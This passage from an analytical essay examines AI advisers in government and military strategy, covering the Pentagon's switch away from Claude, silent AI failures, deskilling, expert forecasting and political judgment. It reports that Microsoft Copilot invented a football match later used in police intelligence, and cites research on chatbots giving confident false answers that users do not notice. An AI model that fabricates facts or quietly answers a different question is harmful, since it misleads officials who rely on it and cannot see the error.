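Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model authorised on the Pentagon's classified networks until early 2026. A contractor quoted in a Reuters story in Air Force Times (2026) estimated that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months.

Even unclassified government systems lag behind what people can buy for themselves. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), a US official says that twenty minutes with a paid Claude account at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. An analyst who gets used to the paid account will find it very hard to work on government systems.

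This is still the least dangerous of the five events, because staff know when it will happen. Analysts who work by hand on the secret network every day also stay in practice and keep their understanding of the file. They become more vulnerable once the tool is available there and they stop working by hand.

#### A supplier that withdraws or is barred

The best-documented cases followed a contract dispute. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon refused any such limits. In late February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. PBS reported that most had to stop at once, while the Pentagon got six months.

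The State Department had to replace Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model behind its internal chat tool, StateChat, with an older OpenAI model, GPT-4.1. According to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026), this moved the training data cutoff back from June 2025 to May 2024. StateChat still worked, but the new model's training data contained nothing about the fall of the Assad government in Syria in December 2024, so it could mention that event only if a user or another source supplied the information.

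Some Pentagon staff went back to searching large datasets with Microsoft Excel, a task Claude had been doing, an official told Reuters. Some delayed the change because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows, and developers were frustrated at losing the agents they had made to sift data. Others expected the dispute to end and prepared to switch back. A source close to the defence contractor Palantir told Scientific American that installing a new model is quick. The magazine's article, *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, found that the hardest part is rebuilding everything that people had connected to the old one.

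By September about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, according to Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research and engineering. Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the merits of the dispute. He also said that military users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude, though he had an interest in presenting the move as a success. An appeals court upheld the exclusion later that month (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The Pentagon stopped using Claude by early October, later than planned, according to a BBC report summarised in Korean in 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026).

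Most users who lost the supplier switched machines, and some of them worked manually for a while. None of these reports examines whether the analysis got worse in the meantime.

Suppliers can also withdraw their services. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to the Israeli military after finding evidence for allegations of mass surveillance of civilians. Lawfare reported that Israeli outlets had quoted military officials as saying that Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit, had expected this and backed up its data. But a backup doesn't replace the AI services or help analysts understand what the data show.

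#### Rival systems that disagree

Marcus points out in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's system got the news right on the morning of the Maduro raid, while ChatGPT and Perplexity got it wrong. One Pentagon contractor complained that even a single system, xAI's Grok, often gave inconsistent answers to the same query.

Erskine and Miller expect such conflicts inside governments. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of them rivals, and each is likely to develop AI systems for its own purposes. A president in a crisis might receive competing AI assessments, or a single one that keeps only the points common to all the systems. There is no public case of this yet. The Pentagon's move from one model to several makes it more likely, but also protects against losing a supplier.

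When two systems disagree, staff at least learn that something needs attention. Someone then has to choose between the answers. An official who has worked on the file will have reasons for preferring one, but an official who hasn't might pick the more fluent answer or the one the minister will like.

### Failure without a signal

The pilots of Air France 447 knew within seconds that the autopilot had disconnected, because it gave a warning. An AI adviser that begins to fail may keep producing paragraphs of the usual length and tone. Researchers on automated driving call this kind of failure silent. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) explores one response, which is to give drivers displays that improve their awareness of the situation before anything goes wrong.

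A British police force has already had such a failure. The authorities banned fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from its November 2025 match against the Birmingham football club Aston Villa. The intelligence that West Midlands Police had gathered included a match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that the force did not use AI and blamed one person's Google search. In January 2026 he apologised and told them that the match had come from Microsoft Copilot, according to the Guardian report reprinted by the AI Incident Database (2026).

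By then the government had asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to look into the intelligence. It collected about 200 documents and interviewed 20 people, one of whom called the error "an AI hallucination" (quoted in Commsrisk). The inspectorate had other concerns about how the force handled intelligence besides the invented match, so Copilot doesn't account for the whole affair. In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC, was investigating Guildford, who had left the post, along with three officers and a staff member (IOPC, 2026).

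Nobody took over from the machine here because the people who needed to didn't know it had failed. The head of the organisation didn't even know the organisation had used a machine, and an official who doesn't know that cannot decide to check the file by hand.

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to measure how often this happens. They used an AI model to label 100,000 English ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model classed 63% of them as failures, and in 79% of the failures the user gave no clear sign of a problem. In some of these, ChatGPT gave a false answer with complete confidence and the user accepted it. In others, it answered a slightly different question from the one asked, plausibly enough that neither it nor the user pointed out the difference.

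The 79% overstates how often people were fooled. Most of the conversations contained only one message from the user, so someone who spotted the mistake and left looks the same as someone who believed it. In longer conversations the share was 50%. Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the old prompts to newer models, and the failure rate dropped from 41.7% to below 10%. They found that most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but no user saw those answers, so this doesn't show whether people would have noticed.

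Visible failures were most typical of software development, where a program stops working and an expert complains. A wrong assessment of a foreign leader's intentions causes no such failure, so staff may learn that it was wrong only months later, or never.

*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes how AI models given a narrow task can leave out safety-critical signals that they would otherwise have reported. The paper calls this a new irony of automation, because people use such systems to catch hazards, and a person who trusts the system is the least able to notice what it left out. For example, if an official asks an AI adviser to summarize a rival's position in trade talks, the adviser might leave out a line about naval reservists because it has nothing to do with trade.

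### An illustrative desk with forty cases

Even if staff always know when to take over and the AI makes no mistakes, automation can leave them worse at the cases that remain, because they get less practice. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a desk which practises n cases a year handles a share n/(n+4) of its cases well. This formula assumes that people improve with practice, quickly at first and then more slowly. With 40 cases a year the desk handles 91% of them well, and with 4 it handles half of them well.

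A desk that does all 40 of its cases by hand therefore mishandles 9% of them, or 3.6 a year. If an AI takes 38 cases and makes no errors, the staff practise only on the remaining 2, so they handle 2/(2+4), or one third, of them well. The desk's errors fall to 1.3 a year, but staff now mishandle 67% of the cases they have to take over, up from 9% when they handled all 40.

Whether this is an improvement depends on which cases come back to the desk. The desk is worse off if a mistake on one of them does more than 3.6/1.3, or about 2.7 times, as much harm as a mistake on an average case. That would be unusual in many offices, but a desk that routinely drafts parliamentary answers and is left with threats of war would easily exceed that ratio.

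AI errors lower the threshold further. If the AI mishandles one of its 38 cases a year, the desk has 2.3 failures and the threshold falls to about 2. With two AI errors it falls to about 1.2. With three, the desk fails more often than it did by hand, so it is worse off even if every mistake does the same harm.

| Arrangement | Share of staff's cases mishandled | Failures a year | Worse than working by hand if a mistake on a leftover case costs more than |
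|---|---|---|---|
| Staff do all 40 cases | 9% | 3.6 | – |
| AI does 38, no errors | 67% | 1.3 | 2.7 times the average |
| AI does 38, one error | 67% | 2.3 | 2.0 times |
| AI does 38, two errors | 67% | 3.3 | 1.2 times |
| AI does 38, no errors, and staff practise on 10 of them | 25% | 0.5 | 7.3 times |

The result improves a great deal if the staff also work through 10 of the AI's 38 cases by hand each year as an exercise. They then practise on 12 cases, handle three quarters of them well, and mishandle only 0.5 of the 2 that the AI leaves to them. Their mistakes on the other 10 do not affect the desk's work, because it uses the AI's versions. If the desk used the staff's versions instead, the staff would mishandle 3 real cases out of 12, nearly as many as before they had the AI.

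The formula is certainly too simple. It counts only this year's practice and ignores what staff learned earlier, so the 67% figure describes a desk some years after it adopted AI. A desk that adopted AI last month would do far better, because its staff still have their old skills. The formula also treats all cases as equally difficult, although the ones an AI cannot do are probably harder for people too. The 4 is arbitrary. Replacing it with 1 moves the 2.7 threshold to about 1.5, and replacing it with 10 moves it to 4.8, but in both cases the desk still has fewer failures overall and a higher failure rate in takeovers.

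The most important assumption is that routine cases prepare people for the hard ones. In the formula, a weekly update gives as much practice for a crisis as another crisis would. If routine work did not prepare staff for the hard cases, those who did all 40 by hand would still have only 2 relevant cases a year to learn from. They would mishandle 1.3 of those 2, as they do with the AI, so handing over the other 38 would not make them any worse at the hard cases.

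Strategic staff who spend a year writing updates about a border are surely better prepared for a crisis there, because they know the situation. The practice may help them much less in judging whether to risk a war over the border.

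## Whether strategic judgment is a skill like flying

The staff of the forty-case desk got worse with less practice only because the formula made skill depend on practice. Bainbridge could safely assume that it does, because a plant obeys physics. Operators who run one for years learn how it behaves, and their managers can see the difference in the output. An official who has spent twenty years on a rival state may or may not judge its intentions better than a clever newcomer. If experience doesn't improve that kind of judgment, AI can't erode it by reducing practice.

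### When experience makes people better

The best-known account of when experience produces good judgment is *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had expected to disagree but reached the same view. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of one good plan, ran it through in their heads and acted on it. Kahneman had spent his career studying mistaken intuitions, including his own. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well, but the training school's results showed that his assessments barely predicted how candidates performed.

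Kahneman and Klein agreed that skilled intuition is a kind of recognition, in which something in the situation matches a pattern the person has learned. This requires an environment regular enough to contain cues that go with particular outcomes, which they call high validity. The person must also have had the chance to learn the cues through prolonged practice with quick and unambiguous feedback. Nurses in a newborn unit could pick out infants with life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Sick infants do show early signs, and the nurses had seen many sick infants. A share trader may have just as many years of experience, but share prices already reflect any public information that would predict them, so there is very little to learn.

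People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have this kind of skill. Kahneman and Klein point out that flimsy evidence makes people too confident when it is also repetitive. An official who reads five reports that all rely on the same source will probably feel more confident than an official who reads only one of them.

Bainbridge asked for frequent use and feedback, which covers the chance to learn. The need for a regular environment goes beyond what she asked for, and it is the condition strategic staff seem least able to meet. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that sorted professions by how well their experienced members perform. Test pilots and photo interpreters did well, while intelligence analysts, stockbrokers and clinical psychologists did badly. Many photo interpreters work for intelligence agencies, so the same agency may include both work that experienced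 staff do well and work that they do badly.

Kahneman and Klein think that most professions have "fractionated expertise", meaning that people are expert at some of their tasks but not others. An analyst may know a great deal about one international conflict and get plenty of feedback on short-term judgments, while the feedback on long-term ones is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". The analyst then carries the confidence earned on short-term judgments over to long-term ones without justification.

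### Flying and strategy compared

| Feature | Flying an airliner | Strategic judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of feedback | Seconds for a movement of the controls, minutes for a landing | Hours for a draft, years for a policy |
| Agreed right answers | Yes, for most tasks: a speed, a height, a written procedure | Often for facts, eventually; seldom for decisions |
| Comparable cases | About 200 landings a year for a short-haul first officer | A few serious crises in a career, all different |
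| Simulators | Close copies of the aircraft, which engineers can check against real flights | War games, in which other people guess how the rival would react |
| Thinking adversary | None; ice does not try to deceive the crew | A rival that hides its intentions and reacts |
| Who does the work | Two or three people with known tasks | Many people in several departments |
| Moment of failure | Usually clear: an alarm, an abandoned landing, a crash | Often unclear; people dispute whether a policy failed at all |

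Facing a thinking adversary, one of the differences in the table, does not by itself prevent expertise, since poker players face one and still become experts. Kahneman and Klein count poker, and even warfare, as uncertain but highly valid environments, because the better move reliably improves the odds. Officials lack the thousands of hands, each with a quick result, that poker players learn from. An official who makes only three comparable decisions in a career cannot tell good judgment from luck.

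Good simulators could make up for the shortage of cases. A pilot can stall a simulated aircraft at 35,000 feet twenty times in a morning, and it falls much as a real one would. But winning a war game mainly teaches a player what the organisers believe about the rival. The game can still help two departments discover that they have misunderstood each other's plans.

Colleagues can catch one another's mistakes, and a department can retain knowledge that one of its members has forgotten. But teamwork also makes it hard to tell whose judgment was good, so an official may learn little from a joint paper that turned out well.

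Feedback can also teach people the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein, borrowing a term from the psychologist Robin Hogarth, call environments where this happens "wicked". An early twentieth-century physician often had hunches about which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid, and felt their tongues to check. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true. Similarly, an official may warn that a neighbouring state is hostile. If the government then moves troops to the border and the neighbour responds by moving its own, the official will seem to have been right.

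### Tetlock's twenty years of scoring experts

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, spent almost twenty years scoring experts' predictions. For the study behind *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he recruited 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics, including journalists, foreign policy specialists and intelligence analysts. Collins's *Expert Political judgment* describes a typical question, which asked whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Experts divided ten points among the three outcomes according to how likely they thought each one was. Some accounts of the study count about 28,000 predictions and others 82,361, probably because each answer contained three ratings.

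The average expert's forecasts were slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. Specialists forecasting in their own field struggled to beat experts from other fields. How people thought made more difference than what they believed. Those who drew on many small ideas and tolerated contradictions did better than those who explained everything with one big idea.

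People often go too far and quote this as proof that experts know nothing. Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the Berkeley undergraduates who took part did terribly, which gets little attention. He also passes on the economist Bryan Caplan's point that the format made random guessing look better than it should, because all three options were always sensible. Experts got no credit for knowing that an economy won't grow by a million per cent next year. The comparison with the simple rule is more damaging to the experts, because a ministry could use the rule.

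Kahneman and Klein concluded from the same research that long-term forecasting of political events is "simply impossible", however experienced the forecaster. They classed it with predicting share prices as an environment of roughly zero validity. Tetlock disagrees. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) checked some forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that did not come due until 2022, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Specialists had beaten generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change.

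Tetlock and colleagues list many weaknesses in this result. The samples were small, the forecasters were rushed, the probability scale was flawed, and anyone with postgraduate training who saw the topic as central to their work counted as an expert. The result still suggests that validity varies from one political question to another. A state that wants a bomb needs enriched uranium and years of engineering, so a specialist can learn to recognize physical signs that develop slowly. Secession may have no equally dependable signs.

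### What scored practice adds

Tetlock's experts had spent their careers making predictions that almost nobody scored. In a later series of forecasting tournaments, sponsored by the US intelligence community, researchers scored forecasts using the Brier score. In its simplest form, this is the squared difference between the probability a person gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

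Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that training in probability, working in teams and grouping the best performers together each made forecasts more accurate. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that probability training lasting less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% over an untrained group in each of four years. That would turn a score of 0.20 into about 0.18 or 0.19, which is modest but remarkable for so little training. Practice also improved accuracy.

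The tournaments also show that some people are reliably better forecasters than others. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events over two years, and the same people tended to stay ahead, which luck alone would not produce. The best forecasters updated their beliefs often and treated forecasting as a skill that needs deliberate practice, though this is a correlation, and able people may simply enjoy practising. The tournaments changed only the conditions for forecasting, by giving people clear questions and a score, and under those conditions judgment that had looked like guesswork looked more like a skill.

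Part of that skill is arithmetic. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks the chance of nuclear war is 1% each year. If the years are independent, the chance over T years is 1 − (1 − 0.01)^T, which comes to 63.4% over a century. People who add the yearly risks get 100%, and people who average them get 1%. The same formula applies to the rival that might seize an island. If its chance of doing so stays at 20% in every six months, the chance over two years is 59%, so a ministry that still assumes a 20% risk over that period is underestimating it.

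A government can give its own staff scores for their forecasts. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* describes a British forecasting tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, in which civil servants, intelligence professionals and diplomats anonymously forecast geopolitical events and comment on one another's reasoning. The tournament can only include questions that later events will answer, which excludes most of what ministers ask.

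### AI forecasters in 2026

AI has improved quickly at forecasting, the part of strategic work that can be scored. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points a question. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 93% of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

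Individually, the professionals did a little better than the team result suggests. Four of the ten beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine a season earlier. The choice of bot also matters a lot. A team of all 274 bots finished 12 points a question behind the professionals.

Other comparisons point the same way. In July, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reported that the best AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, the people with the best records in earlier tournaments. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew his claim of a year before that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, though he has since worked with a company that sells AI forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that the benchmark has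 a fundamental flaw that another round like the last would not fix, and that AI has not equalled superforecasters in Good Judgment's own client work. The client work is a small sample, however, and Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions.

A more technical objection is that the benchmark can reward copying. For some questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price on a prediction market, which is already a good forecast. *The Copier Line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters on the benchmark scored worse than the price they were given, and that none demonstrably beat it. An AI that copied the price would score very well, but it would have nothing to copy when an official asked about a secret mobilisation on which nobody was betting.

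The questions are also quite different from a policy planner's. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, typical ones in spring 2026 were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. A planner more often needs to know what will happen if the government takes a particular action. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier and that AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions, and wouldn't guess how it compared with an average clever person.

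Causal questions are harder still, because history happens only once. The Institute is therefore testing AI on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes, which no foreign ministry can do. Antony Blinken, the former US secretary of state, said Washington was reluctant to give Ukraine long-range weapons partly because it feared Russian nuclear use, even if the risk only "went from 5 to 15 per cent". Both figures, which come from the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), are conditional forecasts, and nobody will ever see what Russia would have done if Washington had chosen differently.

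Most desk officers are not professional forecasters, so the best AI systems probably already forecast better than they do on short-term questions with clear answers. Nobody seems to have tested this with officials who could use their classified reporting.

### Iraq, without AI

A fair assessment of AI compares it with real analysts as well as an ideal one. Before the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, American and British intelligence agencies judged that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors who searched the country afterwards found no stockpiles. The agencies' analysts had learned to read, draft and argue without AI and did so every day, yet they got this highly consequential question wrong.

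The case was also unusual in having a clear answer, since most people knew within about a year whether Iraq had the weapons. Yet clear feedback did not settle the argument. In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the opening chapter of his book, Tetlock describes how supporters of the war responded in 2004. Some still expected the weapons to turn up, or thought that Iraq had smuggled them into Syria. Others called the war "the right mistake", since overestimating Saddam was safer than underestimating him, or said that removing him was worth it anyway. People who can explain away such a clear result will learn even less from the usual, more ambiguous ones.

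The intelligence failure over Iraq shows that practice does not guarantee good judgment. But people remember the case because it was a failure, so it doesn't show how good unaided analysts usually are. It is also unclear whether an AI adviser would have done better with the same reports from the same bad sources.

### Two conclusions from the same weakness

Weak feedback has led people to opposite conclusions about AI. One is that there is little to lose. Someone who holds this view needs three premises:

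1. Experience has not made staff much better at the judgments that AI takes over.
2. AI is at least as good at those judgments as the staff are.
3. Doing that work teaches the staff nothing else that they need.

Tetlock's results support the first premise for forecasts several years ahead. For forecasts a few months ahead, they support it only for staff whose forecasts nobody scores, which is probably most staff at present. The tournaments suggest that these staff could improve.

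The second premise is already plausible for short-term questions. It fits Kahneman and Klein's view that simple statistical rules tend to be more accurate than people when the cues are weak. They cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, in which the rules did better in 63, the clinicians did better in 8, and there was no difference in 65. The rules used the same cues as the clinicians but weighed them more consistently. In one experiment, a formula that copied how each clinician weighed a personality test was almost always more accurate than the clinician it copied. But Kahneman and Klein add that a rule needs a measurable outcome and a body of similar cases, and a planner's conditional questions usually have neither.

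The third premise is the weakest. An analyst who writes a poor five-year forecast about a country has still read widely about it and learned which ministry usually lies. Handing the forecast to AI does little harm unless the analyst hands over the reading too.

The opposite conclusion is that weak feedback makes AI more dangerous, because staff could get worse without anybody noticing and would then miss the machine's errors as well. This view has its own premises:

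1. Staff have some skill that is worth losing.
2. AI takes away the practice that maintains it.
3. Results arrive too late, or too unclearly, to show the decline.
4. Staff need the same skill to catch the AI's mistakes.

The third premise is easy to defend with numbers. The Polish colonoscopy study measured a fall of six percentage points by comparing 1,443 procedures, which four centres performed in six months. A desk that made 20 judgments a year that could later be marked right or wrong would need about 72 years to accumulate as many.

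But the first and third premises are in tension. If results arrive too late and too unclearly for anyone to notice a skill declining, it is hard to see how anyone acquired it. Someone who says that experienced analysts have a fine sense of a rival's long-term intentions, and also that no outcome could show they had lost it, has given no reason to think they have it.

Fractionated expertise, in which people are skilled at some parts of a job but not others, can reconcile these two views. Staff can learn something where feedback is good and then use it where feedback is poor. An analyst who reads daily reporting learns how a foreign ministry normally behaves, and finds out within days whether each small expectation was right. That knowledge later lets the analyst see that an AI's paper about the ministry's long-term plans rests on a misread statement. If the analyst had stopped reading the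 reports, the error would have gone unnoticed, because nobody will learn for years whether the paper was right about the plans. The warning about hidden decay is therefore sound for skills like knowing how the ministry behaves, while the claim that there is little to lose is sound for the long-term forecast itself.

### The parts of the job that resemble flying

Knowing a file comes closest to the nurses' skill with infants. An official who follows one country makes small predictions all the time, such as whether a spokesman will comment or whether a convoy is part of the usual exercise, and the next day's reports show whether they were right. The cues are fairly regular and number in the thousands. Of the skills that reading only AI summaries would erode, this is probably the most valuable and the most like a pilot's sense of where the aircraft is.

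Drafting under pressure also meets both conditions, at least as a writing skill. An official with two hours to produce a page for the minister usually gets it back with corrections the same evening, and does this hundreds of times. The official learns from the corrections what senior colleagues find clear and persuasive, but not whether the assessment was true.

Crisis procedure, like flying, has right answers that people can write down and rehearse, such as who must be told, who can authorise a statement and which line to open to the other side. Real crises are rare and arrive without warning, as the emergency did for the crew of Air France 447. Out-of-practice pilots also forgot procedures first, so an office that lets an AI agent run its crisis checklist should expect its staff to forget the steps fairly soon.

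Negotiating is more like playing poker than flying. The other side reacts within minutes, and a diplomat may go through hundreds of exchanges in one set of talks, enough to learn when a refusal is final. It may take ten years to learn whether the agreement was a good one. As long as people do the talking, AI threatens this skill mostly during preparation, if diplomats rely on a machine to work out their position and then can't say which parts of it matter.

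Short-term forecasting is a borderline case. It resembles flying when someone writes down the question, records a probability and later scores the forecast, but otherwise it is closer to punditry.

Little in the rest of the job offers the practice and feedback that flying does. Nobody gets enough practice at predicting whether a regime will last ten years, or whether a threat will deter a leader who has never faced one. Deciding whether an island is worth a war also involves a choice of aims, which feedback can't settle. President Kennedy's decisions in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 are among the most closely studied in history, yet an official could study them for a whole career without finding out whether he chose well. Forty years later, as Tetlock describes, critics on the left still thought that Kennedy had taken reckless risks and been lucky, while critics on the right thought that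 he had given away too much.

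## Whether AI support leaves more or less room for political judgment

Political judgment means deciding what a state should do when facts are uncertain, aims conflict and no rule settles the matter. It includes deciding how much an island is worth, which no forecast can determine, however accurate. Some writers expect AI to leave officials more of this work, because it will take over much of their other work. Others expect officials to get worse at judgment, because they learned it by doing that other work.

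### Cheap prediction and valuable judgment

The argument that AI support leaves more room for political judgment comes from economics. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, so it covers guesses about the present (whether a blurred shape is a tank) as well as the future. Judgment means deciding what outcomes are worth. A 30% chance of rain doesn't settle whether to take an umbrella, because that also depends on how much you mind getting wet.

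Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that machine learning increases the need for judgment. It makes predictions easier to produce, so organisations will make many more of them, and someone has to decide what each one means for action.

Goldfarb and Lindsay allow an exception for judgment that people can specify in advance. If a commander can write down which action should follow from which prediction, a machine can apply that judgment to thousands of cases, and decisions move to the top of the organisation. If the right action depends on the details of each case, people further down have to make the judgment. Goldfarb and Lindsay compare this to medicine, where some diagnoses lead to one clear treatment, while the treatment of diabetes or depression depends on the patient.

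Goldfarb and Lindsay, like Canter, expect machines to do best where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics and administration. People have the advantage in strategy and command, where data are sparse and the judgments are hard. Intelligence and planning fall in between, with plenty of data but difficult judgments, so people can use AI but must put a lot of effort into guiding and auditing it. Strategic staff do most of their work in these last two areas. Some history also supports their view, since armed forces that automated the collection of information ended up with larger headquarters and better-educated staff.

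The argument is dated in one respect, because it treats AI as a machine for prediction. That was reasonable in 2020, but language models now also draft options and recommendations, and recommending a course of action requires some view of what its outcomes are worth. Johnson, in an article on automating military command, expects the line between machines that predict and humans who judge to become increasingly blurred. Prediction and judgment are still different tasks, but it no longer follows that machines will do one and people the other.

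The comparison with butter also concerns demand. Cheap bread makes people want butter, but it doesn't give them the skill to make it. Judgment could likewise become more valuable while fewer officials have it, and Goldfarb and Lindsay warn against underestimating how much skill their argument requires of junior personnel.

The new work may not be very political either. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, points out that commercial AI succeeds where there is good data, frequent repetition and the rule of law, none of which can be relied on in war. He expects armed forces that adopt AI to build more institutional processes around it, and warns of unmanageable administrative complexity. An official might use the time AI saves to negotiate access to another department's data.

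### Help for tired commanders

The philosopher Karina Vold makes a more practical case. As Erskine and Miller summarise it, AI could help commanders who advise on war by limiting and ranking the possible courses of action, helping them picture the situation, and offsetting fatigue and emotional strain. Vold notes that a US Army handbook lets commanders develop a single course of action when time is extremely short, and that they often choose it by intuition. An AI could compare many more courses before the commander chooses one. A wearable device could warn commanders that they had slept too little to think clearly. Vold's earlier article, *Human-AI Cognitive Teaming*, makes a similar case for using AI to improve leaders' memory, planning and understanding of other minds.

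Vold does not endorse using such systems, and leaves readers to weigh the benefits against risks that include the loss of skill. Some of the benefits also leave more room for judgment than others. A warning about lack of sleep leaves the decision to the person who receives it, while a ranking of military options already includes a decision about how many of one's own soldiers to risk to spare civilians, even if nobody made that decision deliberately.

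Any gain also depends on what organisations do with the time they save. Remarks published by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, contrast two systems for checking whether an attack would be lawful. One answers yes or no at machine speed, while the other finds relevant evidence faster but gives the soldier as much time as before to consider it. A foreign ministry could likewise use AI to find the precedents for a sanctions paper on Monday and still give officials until Friday to debate them.

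### What Bismarck knew

For Goldfarb and Lindsay, judgment mainly means putting values on outcomes. Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas, meant a broader ability. In *Political Judgement* (1957), a BBC radio talk that the *New York Review of Books* printed in 1996, he asked what successful statesmen such as Bismarck understood that cleverer and better-read people did not.

Berlin doubted that political judgment was a science. He argued that specialists could collect historical cases similar to a statesman's current crisis and work out what they had in common. But there would be few such cases, and their common features would be too general to help, because what mattered most might be what made this crisis different. *Isaiah Berlin on prudence, practical judgement and the sense of history* (Hörcher, 2026) also stresses attention to particular circumstances.

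According to Berlin, Bismarck had a capacity for "synthesis rather than analysis". He could take in a mass of shifting details and see how they fitted together, what would follow from them and what would work. Berlin compared this to the way trainers know their animals or conductors their orchestras. He thought experience was crucial to it, but doubted that anyone could literally teach it. He didn't think it was mysterious, and he wanted science to explain whatever it could.

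Much of this ability is prediction in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense. Bismarck could tell how Frenchmen or Russians were likely to react, and an AI adviser that forecast those reactions well would do part of what Berlin admired. Berlin also said that wicked statesmen could have this ability as well as virtuous ones, so it isn't the same as choosing good aims. A ministry might therefore lose its feel for foreign governments and still have good values, or the other way round.

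Berlin chose his examples from people who had succeeded, and some of them may only have been lucky. He is more convincing about the need to know how particular governments behave, and officials can learn this from daily reporting.

### Moral skill and the tragic sensibility

The philosopher Shannon Vallor has extended the idea of deskilling to ethics. Erskine and Miller list her "moral deskilling" among the dangers of relying on AI when deciding whether to fight. Vallor's idea is that moral skill, like other skills, comes from practice, and it draws on Aristotle's view that people become good by forming habits more than by learning rules. An official who has had to weigh the harm to foreign civilians in twenty papers will probably look for it in the next one, but an official who has only read papers in which a machine had already weighed that harm may not notice when it is missing.

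People disagree about how much foreign civilians should count, so it is easier to test whether officials notice a moral question than whether they answer it well.

Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, applies a similar worry to decisions about war. He believes such decisions require a "tragic sensibility", by which he means recognising that foresight has limits, uncertainty is permanent and unconstrained ambition is dangerous. He thinks AI decision support will weaken this disposition.

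Renic makes the argument in an area that should favour AI. The just war tradition, which concerns when and how states may fight, includes two principles that seem to depend on forecasting. A state should not start a war without a reasonable prospect of success, and it should not use limited force if that is likely to escalate. Renic admits that people make such forecasts badly. States have always overestimated their chances of winning, and in 2022 many experts expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly. An AI would have no historical grievances and would not be influenced by its colleagues' mood.

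Renic objects that success has no common scale. For Ukraine it could mean retaking Crimea, recovering everything Russia has seized since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. Nobody can calculate the chance of success until someone has chosen one of these goals. Libya is his best example. When NATO countries intervened in 2011, their victory over the Gaddafi government's forces was never in doubt, and an AI system would surely have predicted it correctly. The country then fell apart. The intervening governments needed to ask beforehand what kind of peace would follow and whether they were prepared to help build it.

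Renic also blames false confidence in measurement for American mistakes in Vietnam, where officials relied on statistics such as the number of enemy dead and neglected Vietnamese history and culture. But officials asked the wrong questions about Vietnam and Libya without modern AI. These cases show that precise numbers can distract people from their goals, but they don't show that AI makes this more likely. An AI adviser might well have raised the danger of collapse if anyone had asked it about Libya after Gaddafi. Renic's claim is that leaders who receive confident probabilities will lose the habit of asking such questions, and he has no direct evidence for that.

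A sense of tragedy can also become an excuse. Pelopidas and Renic, in *The Tragedy Trap*, argue that people too often call an outcome tragic when they could have foreseen it and neglected to act. An official who ignored a good forecast on the grounds that war is always uncertain would make that mistake.

### Reskilling, and in what

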